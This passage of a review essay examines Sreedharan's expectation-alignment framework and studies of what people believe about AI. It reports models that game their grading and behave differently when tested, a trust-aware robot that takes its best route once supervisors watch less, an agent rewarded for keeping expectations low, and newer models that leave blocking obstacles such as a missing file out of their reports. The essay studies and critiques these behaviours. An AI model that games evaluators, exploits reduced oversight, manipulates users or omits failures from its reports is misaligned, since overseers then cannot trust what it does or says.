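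They compared this with asking about every candidate, in four kinds of grid world. On four-by-four grids, the number of questions fell from 3.7–4.8 to 2.0–3.3. On six-by-six grids, the savings ranged from 13 to 40 per cent, but the differences were not statistically significant at the usual threshold. On eight-by-eight grids, the average fell from 11.6 questions to 3.2 in three of the worlds and did not fall in the fourth. Narrowing down the candidates took more than five minutes at that size. Tulli and colleagues ran only three trials per configuration and leave studies with real users to future work.

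They argue that a set of possible user models is always available, because the robot could in principle consider every model that fits the states and actions. But for almost any place, you can imagine a map on which every route runs through it. With no restriction on the models, nearly every state becomes a candidate and the method loses most of its advantage, so the robot still needs to know something about what this tourist believes.

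### Comparison with learning from people

| Approach | What the AI infers | What the person has to know | Where failure starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning | The person's reward, from their behaviour | Their own reward and how to pursue it | The behaviour reflects a false belief or fits several rewards |
| Inverse reward design | The intended reward, from the written one | How the robot will behave in the situations they designed for | The designer is wrong about those situations |
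| Learning from preferences | A reward that predicts people's judgements | What the AI did and whether it was good | People misjudge what they see |
| Goal and expectation alignment | The expected outcome, from the objective and the user's beliefs | What they want, when the robot asks | The AI is wrong about the user's beliefs |

In Sreedharan's approach, the user can be wrong about the robot as long as the robot knows how the user is wrong. If it doesn't, the guarantees can fail without warning. Suppose the robot wrongly thinks the user believes the tin on the top shelf holds poor leaves. "Good leaves" then drops out of F, and the robot never asks about it.

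Researchers outside the human-aware tradition find some of the same weaknesses in learning-based methods. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that behaviour gives only incomplete evidence of a person's intentions, even when the AI remains uncertain about its objective. Besides false beliefs about the machine, confusing means with ends can also produce a wrong objective. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers people who value a state for what it leads to. A learning program that concludes they value the state itself will pursue it for its own sake. The paper proves that this causes severe misalignment in a small example, and that even a slight confusion is enough.

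A person with a perfect understanding of the AI could still cause that failure, which counts against the claim that misjudging the AI is central to all value alignment problems. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) offers a more cautious account, based on the economics of delegating work to an agent. It treats misspecified objectives and unequal information as separate sources of misalignment, whereas Sreedharan mostly treats unequal information as a cause of misspecified objectives.

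*Expectation Alignment* partly addresses the confusion of means and ends by considering the policies that the whole reward function would produce in the user's model, rather than the size of each reward. A high reward on an intermediate step therefore doesn't make that step a goal. But if every optimal policy passes through the step, it remains a candidate goal, and the robot can ask about it when it gets in the way.

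### Systems that game their grading

In all of these proofs, the robot faithfully optimises the objective it has. It plans with an explicit model, asks a question when the algorithm requires it, and acts on the answer. Developers of large AI models can't assume this, because training rewards whatever behaviour scores well.

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center and helped develop training from human feedback, made this problem central to his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reported his warning that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to exploit the grading. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) quoted him as saying that AI systems "when tested, can become aware that they are being tested". He added that they already adjust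 their behaviour to what they think an evaluator is looking for.

Sreedharan's definitions cover part of this. Developers choose a grading scheme because they expect it to produce a helpful model, and if the highest-scoring behaviour is unhelpful, the scheme is a misspecified reward. The remedy is harder to apply here, because it needs a system that uses its model of people's beliefs to find out what they want. A system that games its evaluators already uses some such model to raise its score, and a more accurate model of their beliefs could make it better at gaming. The three papers don't show how to train a system that would run their algorithms honestly.

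Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, deal with trained systems more directly. They start from an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. People judging it on video sometimes thought the hand had grasped the ball when it was only in front of the ball, and their approval rewarded the wrong behaviour. Lang and Forré propose treating feedback as a judgment of what the evaluator believes the AI did.

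In their model, the evaluator gives each feature of behaviour a value, and the feedback is the sum of those values, weighted by how strongly the evaluator believes each feature to be present. Suppose an evaluator gives the hand a score of 1. A trainer who assumes that the evaluator saw correctly will attribute the score to "hand in front of ball", while a trainer who knows that the evaluator mistakenly saw a grasp will attribute it to "ball grasped". Lang and Forré prove that feedback can determine the worth of every possible behaviour if the evaluator's beliefs cover the combinations of features that can occur. If evaluators never believe that the hand has damaged the ball, for example, their feedback can't show how much they would mind.

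This approach puts the model of human beliefs in the training procedure, so it doesn't depend on the AI's cooperation, but the trainer needs to know what evaluators believe. Lang and Forré suggest estimating these beliefs with adapted foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind current chatbots, but their paper is theoretical and they haven't tested the idea.

Tsoi, Hsiung and colleagues (2026), in *Coadaptive Value Alignment*, share Sreedharan's complaint about existing methods, which they say send information only from the person to the machine. Their agent tracks the user's trust and expectations and tries to change them, for instance by slowing down to win back trust. In a small study, students steered a four-legged robot competently or incompetently, as instructed. Ratings from observers who didn't know the instructions correlated with those instructions at 0.69. This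 supports the unsurprising premise that a robot's conduct changes what people think of it.

The agent's reward includes the user's satisfaction as well as progress on the task. Tsoi and colleagues suggest that the agent might sometimes pleasantly surprise the user by exceeding low expectations. That gives it an incentive to keep expectations low, which is a way of manipulating the user. They acknowledge that any agent able to influence people for good can also manipulate them, but argue that an explicit model at least lets designers set limits, such as a cap on how quickly the agent may change someone's trust.

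van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable Misalignment*, give more of the work to designers. They argue that full alignment is impossible, and that people need to be able to anticipate roughly what a robot can and cannot do, as they do with animals. A robot's form can mislead them. Atlas, a humanoid robot from Boston Dynamics, has joints that let it stand up in ways no human can, so people who judge it by its shape won't foresee everything it might do. van Lier and colleagues would remove misleading features, such as eyes that cannot see, or restrict the robot to movements that its form suggests. If a mismatch has to remain, they would have the developer demonstrate it. This could correct many users' beliefs at once without a separate model of each person, but designers would need to know what people infer from a face, a voice or a pair of legs.

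## Studies of people: what users believe about AI and why it matters

Sreedharan's view depends on two claims about people. The first is that their beliefs about an AI shape what they ask of it and how much they rely on it. The second is that they do better when the AI corrects those beliefs or acts in line with them. Researchers can't test either claim with simulated users, because simulated users believe and want whatever the programmer has specified.

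### Robots with a different map

In 2018, Chakraborti and colleagues, with Sreedharan as joint first author, reported two small studies that tested model reconciliation on people. Both used the story of the rescue robot and its remote commander.

In one study, students played a robot explaining its route to a teammate with a faulty map. Each student saw the true map, with the route marked on it, next to the teammate's map, and had to annotate the teammate's map to show that the route was correct and the best available. The researchers excluded five people who had misread the instructions, leaving 22, who each explained 12 routes. The 12 people who could give as much information as they liked mostly marked every difference between the maps. The ten who had to give as little as possible mostly marked the smallest set of corrections that would make the route optimal on the teammate's map, the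 same set the algorithm computes.

People seem to explain things much as the algorithm does, but the experimenters had shown them how to annotate a map and asked them to do so. Some participants also wrote other kinds of notes, such as ones comparing the route's cost with that of an alternative. Participants were more confident that map corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient.

In the other study, 27 people played the commander and were told that their map might differ from the robot's. The robot proposed a route, and the player had to judge whether it was the best one or merely workable. Players earned 50 points for a right answer and lost five if they asked for an explanation, which consisted of corrections to the map. Those who asked for one were overwhelmingly right, and most of them strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown. Players asked less often when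 the route already made sense on their own map, though still about a third of the time. The exact rates are uncertain because the paper bases them on at least 382 cases, but 27 people with 12 maps each could have produced at most 324.

All the explanations in this game were map corrections, so the game can't show that such corrections work better than other kinds of explanation. One version listed every difference between the maps, but a robot could have conveyed the same facts by sending its own map, without modelling the player.

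In *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, Sreedharan and his co-authors concede that model reconciliation assumes a perfectly rational person, but they add that studies have still found the explanations useful in many scenarios. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) cites the map studies as evidence that the approach is natural and effective. Those studies support the claim of usefulness, at least for map puzzles. Establishing psychological validity would also require evidence that people really carry something like a planning model of the machine and judge its behaviour by it. In the map studies, the experimenters supplied that model as a map and warned people that it might be wrong, so the results show that people can reason with such a model when they are given one.

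### Trust as something to spend

A robot can perform worse when it behaves as people expect. In the commander game, the routes that matched the player's map had an average plan cost of 16, against 5.5 for the robot's own best routes. *Trust-Aware Planning*, a 2021 paper by Zahedi, Sreedharan, Mudit Verma and Kambhampati, proposes a robot that takes the expected route until its supervisor trusts it enough to watch it less, and then switches to its own best route.

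They recruited 79 people, nearly all students at their university, to supervise a robot for ten rounds. In each round, a participant could watch the robot and stop it, or label pictures for extra points and risk a penalty if the robot failed. The instructions said to expect the shortest path, and an on-screen note warned that the robot might understand the map differently and might be wrong. The robot's map and the supervisor's map differed by design, and in three of the four tasks the robot's best route was impossible on the supervisor's map.

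One group had the trust-aware robot. The other groups each had a robot that always took the expected route, one that always took its own best route, or one that chose between the two routes at random. Zahedi and Sreedharan excluded everyone who had watched three rounds or fewer, and judging from their statistics, about 52 people remained. In the last round, trust on a scale from 0 to 1 averaged 0.74 for the trust-aware robot, 0.55 for the random one and 0.39 for the one that always took its own best route.

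The trust-aware robot also had a lower total cost than the one that always did what people expected, 156 against 3,170. But most of the difference comes from one map, where the expected route has a cost of 500 and the best route has a cost of 19. On the other three maps, the costs of the two routes differ by nine or less.

The robot that always took its best route ignored the supervisor's map, so this experiment comes close to comparing a machine that models the user's beliefs with one that doesn't. It shows that ignoring those beliefs reduces trust. It is less clear whether ignoring them also makes the work go worse, because none of the three hypotheses was about the difference in total cost between these two robots.

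The policy is also worrying, since the robot earns trust by doing what people expect and uses that trust when they are less likely to be looking. Zahedi and Sreedharan assume that the robot's model of the task is correct, in which case an unwatched robot does no harm. For a robot whose model might be wrong, they suggest a heavy penalty for failures that nobody observes, so that it doesn't build up more trust than it deserves. They did not test that version on people.

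### Learning when an AI fails

Researchers outside Sreedharan's group have mostly studied whether users can work out what an AI is good at. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) hired 25 online workers for each version of a game in which an AI called Marvin inspected objects on an assembly line. The workers could not judge the objects themselves. Accepting Marvin's verdict earned them 4 cents if it was right and cost them 16 if it was wrong. They could instead press a button that computed the correct answer, but they earned nothing for doing so. Accepting was therefore worthwhile only when Marvin was more than 80 per cent likely to be right, so a worker could do well only by learning where it failed.

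On average, workers learned this gradually. One worker needed about 45 rounds to discover that Marvin failed on all small circles, after first suspecting only the red ones. Scores were higher when one simple rule described the errors, and lower when the errors took two rules to describe or the objects had more features. When Marvin could fail on either side of the rule, the share of workers who made the right choice stayed near half. Bansal and colleagues conclude that two equally accurate systems can lead to different results for the team. They excluded the lowest-scoring quarter of workers as likely spam, which may also have removed people who tried and failed to learn, so learning Marvin's errors could be harder than these results indicate.

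What users have learned about an AI can also go out of date. The same group argues in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) that an update can make an AI more accurate but make the human-AI team perform worse, if the AI no longer behaves as the user has learned to expect.

People also bring existing beliefs about AI. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) had 203 online workers answer sets of 12 trivia questions and estimate, after each set, their own score and a teammate's. The teammate was either a person or an AI that the researchers had matched to score about as well. Workers who never saw the real scores rated the AI 3.0 points above themselves and a human teammate 0.8 points above. Those who saw the real scores after every set adjusted their estimates quickly at first, but after 16 sets they still rated the stronger AIs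 about 0.6 points above equally good people.

Someone who expects an AI to win at trivia would usually be right today, so that part of the result is out of date. A second finding may be less dated. Workers expected an AI's abilities to vary much less across topics than a person's, and they kept underestimating how much the AI's abilities varied even after seeing its scores.

### What people infer from a language model's answers

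In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) examined how people use a language model's answer to one question to predict whether it will get another right. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and revised their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements across 79 kinds of task. Wrong answers changed people's minds more often than right ones. Some of the inferences would have been reasonable about a person but were wrong about the model. For example, people who saw Llama-2 solve an economics problem became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, but it then got the arithmetic wrong.

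Vafa and colleagues then estimated how well eight models would do if people used them only where they felt confident enough. When people needed to be just 50 per cent sure, GPT-4 came first, with a score of 0.569 out of 1. When they needed to be 99 per cent sure, as they might if mistakes were serious, it came last with 0.379. This reversal has attracted attention because it suggests that a more capable model can do worse when people choose where to use it, but the top score at that level was only 0.013 higher. The study also simulated people's choices with a program trained on the survey answers, rather than observing them.

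In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to read an AI's explanations of its answers and judge how likely each answer was to be correct. They measured how often a right answer received more confidence than a wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models' internal confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while people who read the standard explanations scored about 0.6. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

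Steyvers and colleagues then had the models write explanations that sounded sure, somewhat sure or not sure, and people's confidence followed the wording. To simulate a model that communicates its uncertainty, they kept only the cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In those cases, people were better at judging the AI's accuracy, but their own answers to the questions did not improve.

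This remedy works only as well as the model can detect its own errors. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviewed published results and found that confidence signals typically score between 0.70 and 0.85 on the same measure for realistic factual questions. In one of its examples, a model would have to withhold more than half of its correct answers to cut its error rate from 25 to 5 per cent.

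### An obstacle that goes unmentioned

The models in these experiments are old, but newer ones can also give users a false impression. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

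Sreedharan's framework can describe the harm, though this application of it is not OpenAI's own analysis. Suppose a manager asks an agent to summarise sales from 12 monthly files. The March file is missing, and the agent summarises the other 11 without saying so. Every sentence in the summary may be true, but the manager's model of the AI (M^R_h) now includes "it read all 12 files", and she may base next year's budget on that. Adding one fact, that the March file was missing, would reconcile her model with the agent's actual one.

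The agent would need a second-order model to see that this fact matters, because it would have to recognise that the manager will take silence to mean that nothing went wrong. But it could also avoid the problem by following a rule to report anything that blocked its work. OpenAI says that added instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions. A model of the user becomes more valuable when an agent meets hundreds of small obstacles in a long job and only a few would change what the user does next.

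The model may have left this out because it learned in training that reports that mention no problems get better ratings, not because it lacks a picture of the user's beliefs. In that case, a more accurate picture would not help.

### What users and designers say

In the position paper *We Need Practical AI Alignment Methods to Mirror Human Reasoning*, Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) propose reducing the mismatch by changing the AI instead, so that it reasons as its users do. They asked 150 people in the United States to choose between hypothetical AIs of equal accuracy. In five of 16 areas, including moral advice, bail and military targeting, a clear majority preferred the one with human-like reasoning. For weather forecasts and scheduling meetings, many had no preference.

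The survey's wording probably influenced the result, because it described one AI as reasoning like "a thoughtful, informed person" and another as possibly "foreign to human ways of thinking". The survey also measured what people say they want, and they may not be any better at predicting the AI they prefer. Sreedharan's approach requires the machine to model what the user expects, but not to think like the user.

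Smart-home device makers already manage users' expectations manually. For *From Rights to Rites* (2026), Vishwarupe, Fléchais and colleagues interviewed 33 designers, developers and other staff who work on Amazon Alexa, Google Nest and Microsoft's Azure IoT, mainly for products in India and Britain. These teams set expectations through default settings, tone of voice and the first steps of set-up. They then look for signs of discomfort, such as a household that stops talking to the device, and try to repair the damage with apologies and redesigns.

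Their accounts broaden the idea of an expectation mismatch. A device can do exactly what its owner predicted and still seem rude or intrusive, and correcting the owner's beliefs about its abilities would not fix that. Managing expectations can also conflict with keeping people informed. One interviewee described softening the recording notices that policy requires so that they don't interrupt conversation. This may be more polite, but it may also leave people less aware that the device is recording. Vishwarupe and colleagues did not interview users, so they can't say which effect is stronger.

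### Whether the AI needs a model of the user

The experiments generally found that people's beliefs about AI are often wrong and that experience only partly corrects them. Results differed on whether correcting a belief leads to better decisions. It did for the commanders with the faulty map, but not for the people who read more candid explanations from a language model. The most likely reason is that the second group lacked the knowledge to answer the questions themselves. They gave the AI's answer in 82 per cent of cases. Marvin's supervisors, by contrast, had a button that gave the right answer, so they could earn more by knowing when to distrust him.

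None of these experiments tests the claim that matters most for alignment, which is that people misstate their goals because they have false beliefs about the machine. Participants judged routes, accepted verdicts and estimated scores, but the experimenters set the goal each time. In a direct test, people with true beliefs about a robot and people with false ones would tell it what they want, and researchers would compare the two groups' requests.

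There is also little evidence that the AI itself has to model what a user believes. Three approaches can correct a user's beliefs without such a model. Candid wording depends on the AI's confidence in its own answer, and the Codex instructions depend on a general rule. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023), developers test a system and tell users how it performs on particular groups of cases.

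Only the map experiments had a machine act on a model of the user's beliefs, and the experimenters supplied that model. The original work on model reconciliation also assumed that the machine was given the model, as *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) acknowledges. Vafa and colleagues came closer to having a machine estimate the user's beliefs. Their best program, a small language model trained on the survey, predicted whether a person would change their mind about an AI with a score of 0.81, where 0.5 is chance. GPT-4, given only ten examples, scored 0.64. So a machine can learn to predict some of what people will conclude about an AI, at least on average, but no AI in that study used the predictions to decide what to say or do.
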